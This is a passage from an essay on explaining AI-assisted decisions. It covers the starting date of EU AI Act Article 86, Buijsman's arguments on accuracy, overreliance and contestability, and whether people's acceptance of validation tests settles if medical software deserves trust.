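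Article 86's starting date is less clear than its wording. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which came into force on 27 July, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the rules that classify and regulate Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, which suggests that it already applies. But it depends on the category of high-risk systems, and the rules defining that category don't apply yet, so a refused applicant may be unable to rely on it before December 2027.

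Article 86 requires the explanation to be clear and meaningful. The right to one depends on whether the affected person *considers* the decision harmful, but neither Article 86 nor the GDPR's phrase mentions satisfaction with the explanation. A court would probably have to consider what the recipient could understand. Even so, the hospital couldn't meet its duty to Ms Brandt by showing that her cardiologist was satisfied, and her own dissatisfaction wouldn't prove that it had failed.

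### Accuracy once people use the system

In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026) challenges the appeal to reliability while assuming, for the sake of argument, that only outcomes matter. In high-stakes work a person usually makes the final decision, so the software's accuracy doesn't determine how often that decision is right.

In one study that Buijsman cites, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates with AI help. Those with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort. People can also rely on software too little. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, participants kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements with an AI that was right 86% of the time. Telling people how accurate a system is may not help much. In another study, participants agreed with a model 81% of the time when told it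 was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate.

These results show that hospitals should test clinicians and software together, but not that explanations would solve the problem. Buijsman concedes that common methods such as feature-importance scores have made little difference. He suspects that they fail because they don't make the systems understandable, and cites a few studies in which explanations designed to make the AI's answers easier to check did reduce overreliance. He also accepts that the argument from outcomes favours an opaque system if it still produces better results than an explainable one despite these difficulties.

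Buijsman's other argument is that people need explanations to correct mistakes. They can challenge wrong data if they know which data the software used. But someone who accepts all the facts can challenge the reasoning only if they know what it was. Institutions that can't receive such challenges will repeat their errors, so outcomes suffer over time. Buijsman adds that people have an interest in being heard and in steering their own lives, even when this doesn't change the result.

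He proposes changing what the software does so that a person can explain the final decision without referring to the software. One system for suspected sepsis suggests possible diagnoses and further tests instead of predicting whether the patient has sepsis. The doctor can then use the test results to justify the diagnosis. At a health insurer, software automatically pays claims with high scores and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without its help. Only employees reject claims, so anyone whose claim is rejected can ask a person why. Claimants don't need to contest the automatic decisions because these are all payments.

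The insurance arrangement wouldn't transfer easily to Ms Brandt's hospital. When an insurer pays one claim, it can still pay other customers, but each place the software awards in the monitoring programme is one another patient can't have. The same is true of Tom's kidney queue. Where resources are scarce, people need to be able to contest approvals as well as refusals, so the hospital would have to be able to give reasons for both.

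### Whether people must accept the tests

A satisfaction theorist can reply to London that tests don't remove the need to satisfy people. A trial is useless to a hospital if doctors and patients don't believe the results. Someone has to decide that the sample was large enough and that 85% accuracy is high enough, and the people who rely on the software have to accept that decision.

Advocates of testing and justification grant much of this. Durán and Jongsma admit that the public may distrust a system however good the reasons for trusting it. Babic and colleagues say that patients trust tested drugs largely because they trust the institutions behind them, and that nobody would trust a drug approved by an agency with no interest in patients' safety. But on this view, people have to be satisfied with evidence about the software, or with the body that evaluated it, and they could be satisfied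 without seeing any explanation of its outputs. Durán and Jongsma cite a few qualitative studies in which patients' reasons for accepting medical AI included its reliability, doctors' training and doctors' continued involvement.

Acceptance doesn't make a test sound, either. A company could persuade doctors with a trial that left out the patients its software handles worst, and the doctors' acceptance would not make those patients any safer. The satisfaction theorist is right that hospitals have to persuade people to rely on good evidence. Designers likewise have a reason to consider Hatherley and colleagues' point that clinicians may prefer systems they can understand. But in both cases, whether the software deserves acceptance has to depend on something other than whether people accept it.
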